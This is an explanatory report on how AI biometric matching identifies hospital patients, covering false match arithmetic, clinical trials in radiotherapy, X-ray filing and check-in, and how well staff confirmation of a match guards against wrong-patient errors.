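# Staff confirmation of AI biometric matches in clinical care

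## How a biometric match is made and what staff are asked to confirm

Biometric recognition identifies people by physical features. A camera or sensor records a face, fingerprint, iris or palm vein pattern, and software compares the recording with one already on file. Hospitals and clinics use it to find a patient's record and to check before treatment that the patient is the person named in the order. Lippi, Mattiuzzi and Favaloro (2024) write in *Artificial intelligence in the pre-analytical phase*, an opinion paper on laboratory medicine, that "a very modest number of facilities" use biometric recognition, and that identity cards for outpatients and barcoded wristbands for inpatients are still the usual methods.

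Hospitals that use AI biometric matching often ask a staff member to accept or reject the match before anyone acts on it. This step, called staff confirmation, is intended to prevent wrong-patient errors, in which care, an order or a record entry meant for one patient goes to another. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of patient harm with and without this step, so the evidence has to come indirectly from clinical systems already in use, experiments on face matching, hospital trials of other identity checks, and the law. Interpreting that evidence requires a basic understanding of what the software does before it displays a name and how often that name is wrong.

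### From the camera to a name

Suppose a woman looks into a tablet at a clinic's desk. The software finds her face in the picture and straightens it, and a neural network reduces the face to a template, a list of numbers that represents its features. The software then compares this template with one the clinic made from an earlier photograph when it enrolled her, and produces a similarity score. If the score exceeds a preset threshold, the system declares a biometric match, meaning that it classifies both samples as coming from the same person, and brings up her name and record. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes this sequence for faces in a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main independent tests of these algorithms. Fingerprint, iris and palm systems work in much the same way with different sensors.

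The score is neither a percentage nor a probability, so it is easy to misread. Grother gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from one company scored the pair at 6803.72, and a 2025 algorithm from another scored it at 0.4118. Both scores indicated a strong match, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score that high on the same algorithm. A 2014 algorithm gave the same pair 0.562, which is higher than 0.4118, but failed to match them. A receptionist can therefore tell almost nothing from a score alone unless the vendor has explained what it means.

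In one-to-one verification, the software compares the patient with a single record said to be hers, such as the one on her appointment. In one-to-many identification, it searches the whole database for her record. Grother contrasts a system that always returns a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight highest scores, with one that returns only candidates above the threshold, which may be one name or none. NIST recommends judging algorithms with a working threshold for automated uses such as aircraft boarding, where false alarms must be rare and people seldom step in. A hospital that shows one name and asks staff to press "confirm" is using the design meant for these automated uses, with a human check added.

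### Why the threshold cannot remove both errors

A false match occurs when the system attributes samples from two different people to the same person, and a false non-match occurs when it fails to match two samples from the same person. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that result in a false match.

Two photographs of the same person usually score higher than photographs of two different people, but the ranges overlap slightly. A poor picture or ten years of ageing can lower the score of a genuine pair, and some strangers look alike. Raising the threshold rejects more strangers but also more genuine pairs, and lowering it accepts more of both. Only a better algorithm or a better image reduces the overlap. Choosing the threshold is therefore a policy decision, which Grother assigns to the system's owner. In a clinic, that is the hospital, even if nobody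 there knows the threshold can be chosen.

A stricter match threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses, and how many more depends on how much information the sample carries. In results that NIST updated in May 2026, one iris algorithm searched a database of 500,000 people. With one eye and a threshold that allowed a false alarm in 1 search out of 100, it missed 1.2 percent of the people it should have found. Tightening the threshold to 1 in 1,000 raised misses to 11.3 percent. With both eyes, the same change raised misses only from 0.51 to 0.61 percent.

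### The arithmetic of searching a database

Verification gives the system one chance to make a false match. A search gives it as many chances as there are records. If the database holds *N* records of other people and the false match rate is *f*, then

expected false matches per search = *N* × *f*

Searching a million records at a false match rate of one in a million produces about one false match on average. Some searches produce several and others none, so the chance of at least one is about 63 percent. The formula is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, where *f* is the false match rate and *N* is the number of records.

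| Records of other people | Expected false matches per search at *f* = 1 in a million | Chance of at least one | False match rate needed for one bad search in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 1 in 10 million |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | 1 in 1 billion |

This is why identification needs a higher threshold than verification to give the same protection. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition...* when describing how agencies configure these systems. The iris figures above fit the pattern, since one false alarm per 1,000 searches of 500,000 people is roughly one false match in 500 million comparisons.

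Verification is also safer because a false match can occur only if someone has already paired the patient with the wrong record, for example by picking the wrong line in the appointment list. A search is risky when the hospital has never seen the patient, because she has no record to find and any name that appears is wrong.

The formula makes assumptions that will often fail in hospitals. It assumes that the system reports everyone above the threshold, but a screen that shows only the top candidate can show at most one false name. The 63 percent figure also assumes that the comparisons are independent, although the expected number does not. The assumption that fails worst is that *f* is the same for every pair of people. Grother reports results for one verification algorithm at a fixed threshold with a nominal false match rate of 0.00003, or 1 in 33,000. Among men aged 20 to 35 from the same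 region of birth, the actual rate ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 1,550, depending on the region. Rates also varied with age and sex. In a search test with the threshold set for a false alarm in 1 out of 500 searches, he reports a false alarm rate of about 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men. A hospital's patients come from the surrounding towns and are likely to resemble one another more than people in a worldwide sample do, so an advertised average may well understate the number of false matches that its staff will see.

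Relatives are the extreme case. Grother lists twins and siblings as a cause of high scores between different people, and twins and other multiples made up 3.2 percent of US live births in 2022. Twins usually also share a surname and birth date, so checking those details is less useful for telling them apart. Grother also lists clerical errors that file one person under two identities. In a hospital that would be a duplicate record, and a search that returns both copies looks like a false match even though the system has identified the person correctly.

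### How accurate the systems are in 2026

NIST's one-to-one face test now covers more than 350 algorithms. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, a trade-press report of March 2026, the algorithm ranked 112th on border photographs had a false non-match rate of 0.0108 at a false match rate of one in a million. This means it rejected about 1 in 93 genuine pairs and accepted one in a million pairs of different people. Edakoth and colleagues likewise put the false non-match rate of modern systems below 1 percent at that setting, on the kind of images that governments use.

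The most recent report on searches comes from a vendor, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which announced in August that it had placed first in NIST's search of 12 million mugshot identities and that its errors in matching visa photographs to border photographs had fallen by more than 40 percent from its 2025 entry. The announcement gives no error rates, so it indicates improvement but not how accurate the system now is. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that a leading algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15 percent of people at one false alarm per 1,000 searches. Earlier, NIST (2019) had found that in at least 5 percent of images the scores were too weak to separate true matches from false ones, and a human had to decide. Much of the older case for human review dates from systems of that kind.

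Fingerprints perform comparably. Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations*, from September 2025, reports a miss rate of 0.1 percent at no more than one false alarm per 1,000 searches, for one vendor's algorithm on 1.6 million images of index fingers. Comparable evidence is missing for palm veins. Grother's list of NIST recognition tests includes face, iris, fingerprint, tattoo and voice, but not palm. Lippi and colleagues quote error rates below 0.1 percent for palm veins and of 6 percent for faces, but both figures are second-hand and the face figure is long out of date. Neither comes with the threshold used to measure it, and an error rate for one kind of mistake means little without the rate for the other.

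These numbers probably apply fairly well to a standing adult at a hospital check-in desk with a decent camera, but less well to a patient on a trolley. NIST's face images come from police, visa and border files, and Grother attributes the remaining errors to very poor image quality, long-term ageing, children and injury, all of which seem likely in an emergency department. He says face recognition is expected to work within limits of pose, light, blur and obstruction. The best algorithms tolerate a lot. In his 2026 demonstration, ten of them searched 12 million people and could find his 2004 portrait from a photograph with the head turned 90 degrees, though this was only one man's face. Children are harder to match. In searches ten years after enrolment, one algorithm from early 2024 missed 15.5 percent of girls and 22.3 percent of boys first photographed in their early teens. Bad images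 can increase false matches as well as misses. Grother shows that both error rates rise as a face turns away from the camera, and that very small, low-resolution pictures produce high scores between strangers.

### What each error does to a patient

A false match can open another person's record. The clinician then sees that person's allergies, medicines and test results, and any orders or notes she enters go into that person's record. If those entries stay there, the record becomes an overlay, a medical record that mixes two patients' information.

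A false non-match is easier to notice than a false match because the system returns no record or rejects the scan. Staff then lose time searching by name, or assume the patient is new and create a duplicate record that lacks the history in the first. This is usually less harmful than a false match, although a missing allergy entry can hurt a patient just as an incorrect one can.

Patient mix-ups cause the same damage when no biometrics are involved. *Patient Identification Errors* (Choudhury and Vu, 2020) describes four events that staff at one large hospital reported within four weeks. A 68-year-old woman who needed scans of her head and abdomen got a contrast scan of her arm, which a doctor had ordered for another patient with the same first name. Technicians scanned two young men with facial injuries, who were in neighbouring emergency rooms, under each other's names, so the wrong results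 went into both charts. A two-year-old wore an eight-month-old boy's wristband until a nurse noticed the next day. A 21-year-old woman wore a 60-year-old man's wristband. None of the patients suffered lasting harm. The events don't show how often a biometric system would cause such a mix-up, but they do show what happens after a patient is given the wrong identity and how people find out. In the case of the two men, the emergency team saw that the scans did not fit their examination findings.

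### What the person confirming can check

Staff can compare two faces and form an opinion, though how accurate that opinion is with strangers is a question for experiments. Edakoth and colleagues note that people have neural systems specialised for faces but none for fingerprints or irises, so reviewers of those needed special training. The same must hold for palm veins, which lie under the skin where staff at a desk cannot see them. A nurse asked to confirm a palm-vein match cannot compare the veins herself, so she can confirm only that the record on the screen seems to belong to the patient in front of her, by asking for a name and birth date or checking a photograph on file.

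A staff check can be more useful after a palm match than after a face match. If the patient states her name and birth date and the nurse compares them with the record, the nurse is using evidence that the sensor never had. A receptionist who compares the patient's face with the stored photograph is using the same evidence as the algorithm, and people whom the algorithm confuses are likely to look alike.

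A check is independent if it uses evidence other than what produced the match, or if the reviewer makes a judgment before seeing the match. The second kind matters for faces. Research on human-machine teams distinguishes sequential work, where the reviewer rules on the algorithm's answer, from pooled work, where both decide separately and the system combines their answers. Edakoth and colleagues describe the usual review of face matches as sequential. Sequential review leaves room for automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output in place of one's own check, so that the system's errors pass. Even a reviewer who looks carefully may defer to the answer already on the screen.

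The protection that staff confirmation gives comes down to two quantities:

chance of acting on a wrong match = chance that the system presents one × chance that staff accept it

The second term refers to wrong matches only. The share of all matches a clerk accepts is not a substitute, because a clerk who accepts 99.9 percent may be doing excellent work if nearly all of them are right, or may be pressing the button without looking. Suppose a hospital runs 50,000 searches a year and 1 in 1,000 brings up the wrong person, which makes 50 wrong matches. If staff accept 40 percent of them, 20 patients go forward under someone else's identity; if staff accept 90 percent, 45 do. Algorithms and thresholds affect the first term, while automation bias and independent checks affect the second.

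The two terms are also linked. A stricter threshold presents fewer wrong matches, but those that remain are the closest lookalikes, and Edakoth and colleagues found that reviewers were less likely to catch them. At the other extreme, a system may always return a fixed number of candidates. If the patient has no record in the database, every candidate is wrong, so the first term equals one and only the staff member's check can prevent a misidentification.

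## Identity checks at the radiotherapy machine and in the X-ray room

A radiotherapy machine delivers whichever treatment plan is open on its console, so a therapist who picks the wrong name from the day's list can give a patient a dose planned for someone else's tumour. Patients come back for many sessions, so a department can enrol each patient once and check them at every visit. Hospitals have tried this with palm veins, fingerprints and faces. In X-ray departments, researchers have tried comparing each new X-ray with the patient's earlier ones to catch images filed under the wrong name.

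### A palm scan that opens the treatment record

Montefiore Medical Center in New York used to identify radiotherapy patients by photograph, name and date of birth, and those checks failed to prevent at least one mistreatment. *Right Care for the Right Patient Each and Every Time* (Basavatia, Fret and colleagues, 2016) describes a department with up to 180 patients on treatment on a given day, where two people with the same or similar names often shared a machine. The department added a palm-vein scanner at the front desk and another at the treatment machine.

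At the first visit, staff photograph the patient, check her details and scan her palm twice under infrared light. On later visits, the registrar checks her date of birth, she puts her hand on the reader, and a confirmation screen appears before the system checks her in. At the treatment machine, a palm scan replaces picking her from a list that can include 30 or more people. After a match, the software sends her record number to the treatment system, which opens her record.

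After a palm match, the therapist can confirm only that the open record fits the person in front of her. Basavatia and colleagues present the scan as an addition to the older checks, but they describe no screen or rule that makes the therapist repeat those checks after a match, and no lock that keeps the machine from running without a match. The scanner opens the right record, but the therapist can apparently still open a record by hand.

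Staff usually repeat a failed scan. If a patient breaks the enrolled hand, a staff member with special access deletes the old scan and enrols the other hand. If neither hand is usable, staff go back to manual identification. Re-enrolment is a weak point because staff have only manual checks to match the new palm scan to the right record, and a mistake would affect every later visit.

Over a year the department enrolled 1,434 patients and logged 15,946 matches and 4,405 failed scans. Basavatia and colleagues call the failure rate of about three per patient acceptably low, but 22 percent of all attempts failed. They attribute the failures to patients who were still learning where to put their hand and registrars who clicked too early. They don't report how many failures ended with someone choosing from the list.

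The paper measured those counts, but its estimate of errors avoided is much less certain. It cites 1,225 radiotherapy misadministrations a year in the United States and suggests that palm scanning could reduce the number substantially, while acknowledging that misidentification causes only some of them. It reports no near misses or mistreatments since the system was installed, and no case in which the system stopped the wrong patient from being treated.

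A year without a wrong-patient error is weak evidence for the palm scanner because these errors are so rare. Vision RT's *Automated Biometric Patient Identification*, a sales page for a competing face system, puts them at between 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 250,000 patient encounters. Even if every palm match had been a separate treatment, the higher rate would produce only about 0.6 errors in the year. At that rate, a department with no scanner would have a slightly better than even chance of seeing none.

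### Fingerprints, and a check of the operation as well

In *Clinical Study of Using Biometrics to Identify Patient and Procedure*, Sohn, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested the Biometric Automated Patient and Procedure Identification System (BAPPIS) in Cleveland with 143 radiotherapy patients and 21 breast-surgery patients. The patient scans one finger, and the system searches its database and displays a photograph of the person it has found. The patient then scans a second finger to confirm the result before the record opens. In the treatment room, the therapist also compares the photograph with the patient.

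Sohn and colleagues allowed a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 for the first finger, so that few genuine patients would fail, and 1 in 100 million for the second. In a database of 1,000 other patients, the first rate would produce about one false match per search, so most of the protection comes from the second finger. Multiplying the two rates gives the 1 in 100 billion they quote, which assumes that false matches on the two fingers are independent and that staff scan both. In 40 of 1,311 identifications, the operator skipped the second finger. Sohn and colleagues suggest that staff lacked training at the start and were busy because they had to run BAPPIS alongside the usual procedure.

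The photograph is an independent check on the fingerprint match because the algorithm never used it, but it doesn't protect against a mistake at enrolment. If a receptionist enrols a patient under someone else's record number, the patient's fingerprint and photograph will both match her at every visit, and the wrong record will open. Asking the patient for her name and date of birth could expose the error.

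In surgery, staff using BAPPIS confirm the procedure as well as the biometric match. The surgeon marks the site on an anatomical sketch in the consulting room, usually with the patient present. At the "time-out", the pause in which the team confirms the patient, the site and the operation, a screen shows the sketch beside a photograph of the patient on the table. The published results include only the radiotherapy patients' fingerprints, so they don't show whether the sketch ever helped staff catch a mistake.

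Sohn and colleagues report no false matches and no wrong patients caught. Receptionists and therapists were supposed to page an investigator if the system named the wrong person, so a false match would have been counted only if they noticed it. Staff also kept asking for names and birthdays throughout, and the study did not compare errors between the two methods. The technology is also dated. The hospital's computers ran Windows XP, and the quoted accuracy of the fingerprint algorithm comes from a 2006 competition.

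### Face checks before treatment

Parker Adventist Hospital in Colorado began using a face check called SafeRT-ID in March 2019. Coverager's *Centura Introduces Facial Recognition for Cancer Treatment* says it verifies the patient's identity and "patient specific accessories" (equipment set up for that one person) before each treatment. According to Biometric Update's *U.S. hospital applies biometric facial recognition to cancer treatment verification*, the aim was to remove human error and consistently verify the correct treatment for the patient. Neither article explains whether a therapist had to accept the result or what happened after a failed scan, and neither mentions a wrong patient being caught.

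One version of SafeRT-ID may have been able to block treatment. Its entry in AccessGUDID, the US device database, lists a model "with interlock", a mechanism that keeps a machine from running until a condition is met. The entry doesn't specify what the interlock controlled, and it marks the model as no longer in commercial distribution. *Artificial intelligence in radiation therapy*, a 2025 review, describes another face recognition system, whose camera identifies people on their way into the treatment room. A similar lock was still only a proposal for that system, which its developers want to connect to the treatment console later.

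Vision RT, which made SafeRT-ID, now sells face recognition as part of its AlignRT positioning system. Innolitics' *K253012* (2026), a summary of the US clearance given in March, lists patient identity verification among the approved uses. In *New Radiation Therapy Technology Delivers Real-time Insights to Enhance Precision*, the hospital group AdventHealth describes the vendor's identity check as "eliminating any risk of misidentification" but gives no error count to support this claim.

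Better data on faces in hospital beds come from a trial in Hiroshima. For *A Clinical Trial Evaluating the Efficacy of Deep Learning-Based Facial Recognition*, Sadahide, Itoh and colleagues (2024) photographed 100 eye-surgery patients with an iPad, sitting and lying down, with eyes open and closed, in good light and near darkness. The software recognised 99.7 percent of unmasked faces and 90.8 percent of masked ones. Lying down, as patients do for radiotherapy, lowered the scores, but most unmasked faces stayed above the threshold. The trial is much less informative about false matches. Sadahide and colleagues used the patients' own scores to choose the lowest thresholds that produced no false matches, so a result of zero was guaranteed. A hundred people also make only 4,950 pairs, far too few to measure a false match rate of one in a million.

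### An X-ray that does not match the one before

A hospital's picture archive stores each X-ray under whatever name was entered at the machine. *Investigation of misfiled cases in the PACS environment* (Morishita, Watanabe and colleagues, 2005) found 139 misfiled cases among 186,521 radiography examinations (0.075 percent) over 25 months at Osaka University Hospital. Staff had typed details incorrectly or had used the previous patient's identification card for the next patient's X-ray.

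Software can look for these errors because chests differ from person to person. It compares the new X-ray with an earlier one filed under the same name and, if the similarity score falls below the threshold, warns that the two may show different people. Unlike a receptionist who confirms a match, staff usually see nothing and have to act only when a warning appears. A false non-match therefore produces a false warning, while a false match lets a misfiled X-ray through without one.

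Morishita and colleagues tried an early version in a second hospital during normal work. It warned correctly for 86.4 percent of X-rays from different patients and wrongly for 1.5 percent of those from the same patient. Their survey of that hospital had found 22 misfiled chest X-rays in 17 months. Since 19 out of 22 is 86.4 percent, the system may well have caught 19 real errors. None of the palm, fingerprint or face systems has a comparable result.

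Ueda and Morishita (2023), in *Patient Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning for Preventing Human Errors*, later trained a neural network for the same task. They tested it on stored images from four collections and reported its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. Suppose a hospital ran the network at that threshold on 100,000 examinations with Osaka's misfiling rate. There would be 75 misfiled X-rays and 99,925 correct ones. With an equal error rate of 2.70 percent, the network would give

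true warnings = 75 × (1 − 0.0270) ≈ 73

false warnings = 99,925 × 0.0270 ≈ 2,698

or about 37 false warnings for each true one. The other collections give very different answers.

| X-rays used in the test | Equal error rate | True warnings | False warnings | False warnings per true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese screening programme, 1986–2004 | 0.0565% | 75 | 56 | 0.8 |
| Yamaguchi University Hospital, 2015–2017 | 0.512% | 75 | 512 | 7 |
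| PadChest, a public collection | 2.70% | 73 | 2,698 | 37 |
| CheXpert, a public collection | 2.96% | 73 | 2,958 | 41 |

Results are best for the screening programme, probably because everyone sat or stood in the same position with the beam passing from back to front. In nearly all the CheXpert images the beam goes the other way, which is common when patients are too ill to stand. A hospital with many bedside X-rays should expect results closer to the lower rows. The Yamaguchi figure may also overstate the network's accuracy, since all those images came from one hospital using similar equipment, and Ueda and Morishita warn that other machines might give different results.

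The misfiling rate matters just as much, and estimates of it vary widely. The 0.075 percent figure covers all radiography at one Japanese hospital about two decades ago and includes only detected errors. *Patient Re-Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning in Trunk Computed Tomography Images* (Ueda, Ogawa and Ishida, 2024) also cites a near-miss rate of 0.002 percent from another study. At that rate, the Yamaguchi figure rises from 7 false warnings per true one to about 257. By contrast, Diagnostic Imaging's *New techniques identify body parts and patients in a PACS environment* (2002) quotes Morishita as putting the filing-error rate for chest X-rays at 1.3 percent, at which true warnings would outnumber false ones. A hospital would have to measure its own rate to predict what proportion of the warnings its staff see will be false.

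Newer software still has this problem. *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval* (Vargas Quiros, Bontempi and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system that checks whether a photograph of the retina belongs to the patient it is filed under. When set to give 5 false alerts per 1,000 correct assignments, the system missed 0.4 per 1,000 wrong ones in images from a long-running study in Rotterdam. At Osaka's misfiling rate, that setting would still produce nearly seven false warnings for each true one, because almost all the files are correct.

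### What the warnings do to attention

If 50 radiographers shared the 100,000 examinations over a year, each would see about 54 false warnings and one or two true ones at the PadChest error rate. A radiographer who dismissed every warning without looking would be right more than 97 percent of the time and might go months without evidence that this was a mistake, which creates an incentive to stop looking. If staff dismissed half of the true warnings, they would let through about 36 misfiled X-rays, compared with two that the software missed. The half is only an illustration, because Ueda and Morishita tested stored images and nobody had to respond to a warning.

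Vargas Quiros and colleagues met the same problem with real warnings when they used their system to find mislabelled images in three research collections. Experts judged each flagged image from the retinal anatomy without seeing the system's score. In the first round on the Rotterdam images, which used the strictest threshold, the system flagged 414 images, of which 215 were wrongly labelled and only one was definitely correct. Most of the rest showed no visible anatomy. In the third round, which used the loosest threshold, 39 of 425 flagged images were wrongly labelled and 246 were correct. In an American collection, the second round found 8 errors among 1,765 flagged images. Part of this decline was inevitable because each round removed the errors it found. The researchers ended the audit once loosening the threshold further brought mostly false alerts. A hospital that runs the check on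 every new image would have to accept those alerts or tighten the threshold and miss more errors.

What the person receiving a warning can check also matters. Diagnostic Imaging reported that radiologists easily recognised false warnings caused by changes in the lungs, such as pneumonia. Spotting a swapped patient from the X-ray alone seems to be harder. *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs* (Tridandapani, Bhatti and colleagues, 2019) summarises three experiments in which readers noticed between 0 and 31 percent of simulated wrong-patient errors without photographs, and between 64 and 94 percent when they could also see a photograph taken with each X-ray. Three of the paper's authors have ties to the company developing the camera. The readers also had no warning to prompt them, so a radiographer who has just seen a warning may do better. Still, a photograph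 gives her evidence that the matching software did not use.

To catch a mix-up from a patient's photograph, the radiologist has to look at it. At Emory University Hospital in Atlanta, where Tridandapani and colleagues attached cameras to portable X-ray machines, radiologists had to scroll past the X-rays to see the photographs. One radiologist read an abdominal X-ray without opening the photograph and missed that it showed a different woman from the one named on the file. A trainee noticed the error six days later while comparing the photograph with a new picture. A technologist recognised the ward in the background of the photograph and took it there, where a nurse identified the woman.

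AuntMinnie's 2013 report *Algorithm identifies misfiled chest x-rays in PACS* describes a proposal to warn staff before an image enters the archive. If the patient were still in the room, a radiographer could ask her name and check it against the order, which would settle most warnings in seconds. However, the algorithm needs an earlier X-ray under the same name for comparison, and 8,417 of the 12,517 patients in the Yamaguchi collection had only one examination.

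A warning based on the finished X-ray also comes after the wrong patient has received the radiation. CT scanning allows an earlier check, because the machine usually takes a quick "scout" image before the main scan. Ueda, Ogawa and Ishida matched these scout images with earlier ones from 4,808 patients, and the correct patient came first in 90.7 percent of searches. That accuracy is probably too low for software to halt a scan by itself, but the software could prompt the radiographer to ask the patient's name again before the main exposure.

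## Finding the right record at check-in and for patients who cannot speak

Radiotherapy staff know which patients are due that day, but a hospital front-desk clerk may have to find one record among hundreds of thousands for someone who has no card or cannot answer questions. Some hospitals and clinics now use face recognition for this. If a clerk accepts the wrong match, everyone who treats the patient afterwards works from another person's record.

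### A face search in Kenyan clinics

Ampamya, Kitayimbwa and Were (2020), in *Performance of an open source facial recognition system for unique patient matching*, tested face recognition at adult clinics run by AMPATH, a programme in Western Kenya that treats more than 95,000 people with HIV. Returning patients often come without their ID number, so staff search for the record by personal details such as name, birth date and address. Misspelt names, swapped first and last names and unknown birth dates often make the search fail. In an earlier test on the programme's records, software that compared such details was right only 50 to 70 percent of the time.

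A research assistant recruited 103 adults as they checked in for routine visits, and the system took an average of 13 photographs of each to enrol them. The matching software was OpenFace, a free program. It turns a face into 128 numbers, and similar faces get similar numbers, according to *Does Father Christmas Have a Distinctive Facial Phenotype?*, a study of facial features that also used it. At a second station in the clinic, the system photographed each patient again and searched for a match among those enrolled.

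The system identified 102 of the 103 patients at the first attempt and the last one at the second. Ampamya and colleagues count the one error as a false acceptance and report no false rejections, although they also write that the patient "was not identified" at first, which suggests that the system found no match. Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where one of the researchers works, also describes the patient as misidentified. If so, the system proposed someone else's record, which is more dangerous than finding no match.

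A success rate of 99 percent among 103 people doesn't carry over to the whole programme. Searching for 103 patients among 103 enrolled faces involves 103 × 102 = 10,506 comparisons between different people. One false match in 10,506 comparisons would mean about nine false matches per search in a database of 95,000. One error is too few to estimate the rate reliably, and the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. OpenFace also dates from 2016, and current algorithms make far fewer mistakes. The second photographs seem to have been taken at the same visit as the first, so the test didn't cover changes such as ageing, weight loss or a new beard. Jaafa, Mokaya and colleagues, who worked at an HIV clinic in the same region, still described studies of how biometrics perform in such settings as limited in *Implementation of Fingerprint Technology for Unique Patient Matching and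 Identification* (2021).

Ampamya and colleagues don't describe what staff would do with a proposed face match. The system notifies the registration team when a new patient's personal details match an existing record, so a clerk would probably be notified of a face match similarly and have to decide whether the record was the patient's. Details that are too unreliable to find a record can still help the clerk check one. Software may fail to link two spellings of a surname, but a clerk who asks for the patient's name can see that both spellings fit. She can also ask for an address or phone number. A second attempt corrected the study's one error, but the researchers already knew who the patient was. A clerk who didn't know would have no reason to request a second attempt without some check of this kind.

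### A phone app for children under anaesthesia

A trial in Seoul comes closer to the hardest cases, such as anaesthetised patients who cannot give their names. In *A Facial Recognition Mobile App for Patient Safety and Biometric Identification*, Jeon, Jeong and colleagues (2019) enrolled 62 children aged 1 to 17 in a phone app. There were 30 outpatients and 32 inpatients, nearly all of them awaiting surgery. At each stop, staff first identified the child in the usual way, for example by name or patient number, and then photographed the child's face. The app showed the child's record if the photograph was more than 95 percent similar to the stored face.

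The app recognised the right child in 285 of 286 checks, including checks on 31 children under anaesthesia. It failed once, on a patient with a compression bandage over the face. Poor lighting could delay the result by up to five minutes. At least one author was affiliated with the maker of the face recognition engine. The phone was a Samsung Galaxy Note 3, so the speed and accuracy figures reflect older equipment.

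Staff identified each child before using the app, so their check was independent of its result. But this also meant the app was used only on children whose identity staff believed they already knew. Jeon and colleagues report no case in which the app's result revealed a staff mistake or staff found that the app was wrong.

The app made no false matches in 8,613 comparisons between different children, but its actual false match rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,900, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a search of 100,000 records would produce about 35 false matches. The trial therefore gives some support for checking a child against one known record, but very little for searching a hospital's database for the right record. Staff had also photographed the children while they were awake, shortly before surgery, whereas an unconscious, unidentified patient brought in by ambulance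 may have no stored photograph. In Hiroshima, Sadahide and colleagues tested only cooperative adults and no one who was unconscious or had dementia.

### Check-in by selfie

Hospitals are now introducing face checks on a much larger scale than in either trial. In February 2026 Mount Sinai, which has seven hospitals and more than 400 outpatient sites, announced that it would be the first health system in New York City to deploy CLEAR1, an identity platform from CLEAR, a company best known for its airport lanes. According to Mobile ID World's *CLEAR Brings Selfie-Based Check-In to Mount Sinai Ambulatory and Urgent Care Sites*, all of Mount Sinai's outpatient practices and urgent care sites now use the technology. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Frictionless access is healthcare’s next front door*, Mount Sinai describes it as optional, with ordinary registration still available.

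According to Biometric Update's *Clear brings biometric identity checks to Mount Sinai hospitals amid privacy scrutiny*, CLEAR1 compares a selfie with the photograph on an identity document and checks that a live person is in front of the camera. A successful match shows that the person holding the phone is the person on the document. The hospital still has to connect that person to a medical record, presumably by name, birth date and similar details. If it picks the record of someone with the same name, every later check-in could open the wrong record, as can happen after an enrolment mistake in radiotherapy. Mount Sinai declined to describe its exact enrolment process to Biometric Update, so it isn't clear who makes this link or whether staff check it.

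Mount Sinai expects the scans to reduce duplicate records, according to Hoodline's *Mount Sinai Puts Your Face On File At Hospitals Across NYC* (2026). CLEAR claims that its product is "improving match rates" at Wellstar, a Georgia health system. Neither claim, one from a customer and the other from a vendor, comes with a count of duplicates or wrong matches before and after the change. CLEAR (2025) also claimed that Wellstar had saved hundreds of staff hours, which measures convenience. Estimates of the underlying problem are also poorly supported. Borole, in *Continuous AI biometric identification*, puts duplicates at 8 to 12 percent of electronic records, but he works for a software company and took the figure from a website that cited a trade association.

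Face check-in plausibly reduces duplicate records, but a hospital could also reduce them by accepting weaker matches, which would place some patients in other people's records. A fall in duplicates indicates better safety only if these overlays have not risen, so a hospital needs to count both.

At Xiamen No. 3 Hospital in China, patients can complete admission and discharge by scanning their face at a terminal in the ward's nurse station. The terminal checks their identity and settles the insurance claim automatically, according to the regional news report *厦门三院“入院一件事”再升级* (文, 邹 and colleagues, 2026). The report doesn't mention a nurse accepting or rejecting the match. The hospital says that moving this paperwork to the wards cut the time from one or two hours to as little as two minutes, and that the service has handled nearly 40,000 visits. Most of those visits probably came before the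 face scan, which was added recently, and the figures don't cover errors.

Identity checks are also moving into record software. In September, McConvey (2026) reported in *LexisNexis brings identity proofing to Epic as ID.me integrates with Oracle Health* that two identity companies were connecting their tools to products from Epic and Oracle Health, both major suppliers of hospital record systems.

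### How a wrong record misleads later clinicians

Suppose the check-in system matches Ms Adams to Ms Baker's record and the clerk accepts the match. A nurse enters Adams's weight and penicillin allergy in Baker's record. A doctor checks a new drug against Baker's list of medicines, finds no conflict and prescribes it, although it conflicts with a medicine Adams takes. The laboratory files Adams's blood results under Baker's name. Baker's record now contains both patients' information, an error called an overlay, and Adams's record doesn't show the visit.

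Later checks may not expose the error. If the desk prints a wristband from Baker's record, the wristband will match every order in that record, so a nurse who scans it before giving a drug will see a match. The wristband and the order both depend on the clerk's decision at the desk, so the match adds no evidence that the decision was right. Asking Adams to state her name would add evidence about whether it was right, as would a test result that doesn't fit the patient.

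Months later Baker comes in, and the system identifies her correctly. Her doctor sees an allergy she doesn't have and blood results that belong to Adams. No identity check on Baker, however careful, can reveal the error, because she is the right person and the record is hers. The doctor has to notice that the contents look wrong, but if Baker's old kidney results were normal and Adams's were poor, he may conclude that Baker's kidneys are failing and lower the dose of a drug she needs.

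Correcting an overlay is slow because someone has to decide which patient each note and result belongs to. Clinicians may already have acted on some of these entries, and copies may have gone to a pharmacy or another hospital. A wrong match is much easier to fix at check-in, before anyone adds to the record.

### Asking for the birth date first

One way to stop it there is to ask for the patient's date of birth before the scan and search only the records with that date. If a hospital has a million records and the birth dates are spread evenly over 70 years, the number of candidates falls to

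1,000,000 ÷ (70 × 365.25) ≈ 39

At a false match rate of one in a million, the smaller search cuts false matches from about one per search to about one per 25,600 searches.

The real gain is smaller, because people born on the same day are the same age and algorithms confuse people of similar age more often. In one of the tests that Grother reports, the false match rate among young men from one region was about 21 times the nominal rate. If that rate applied to the 39 candidates, a false match would occur about once in 1,200 searches, which would still be a large improvement from asking one question.

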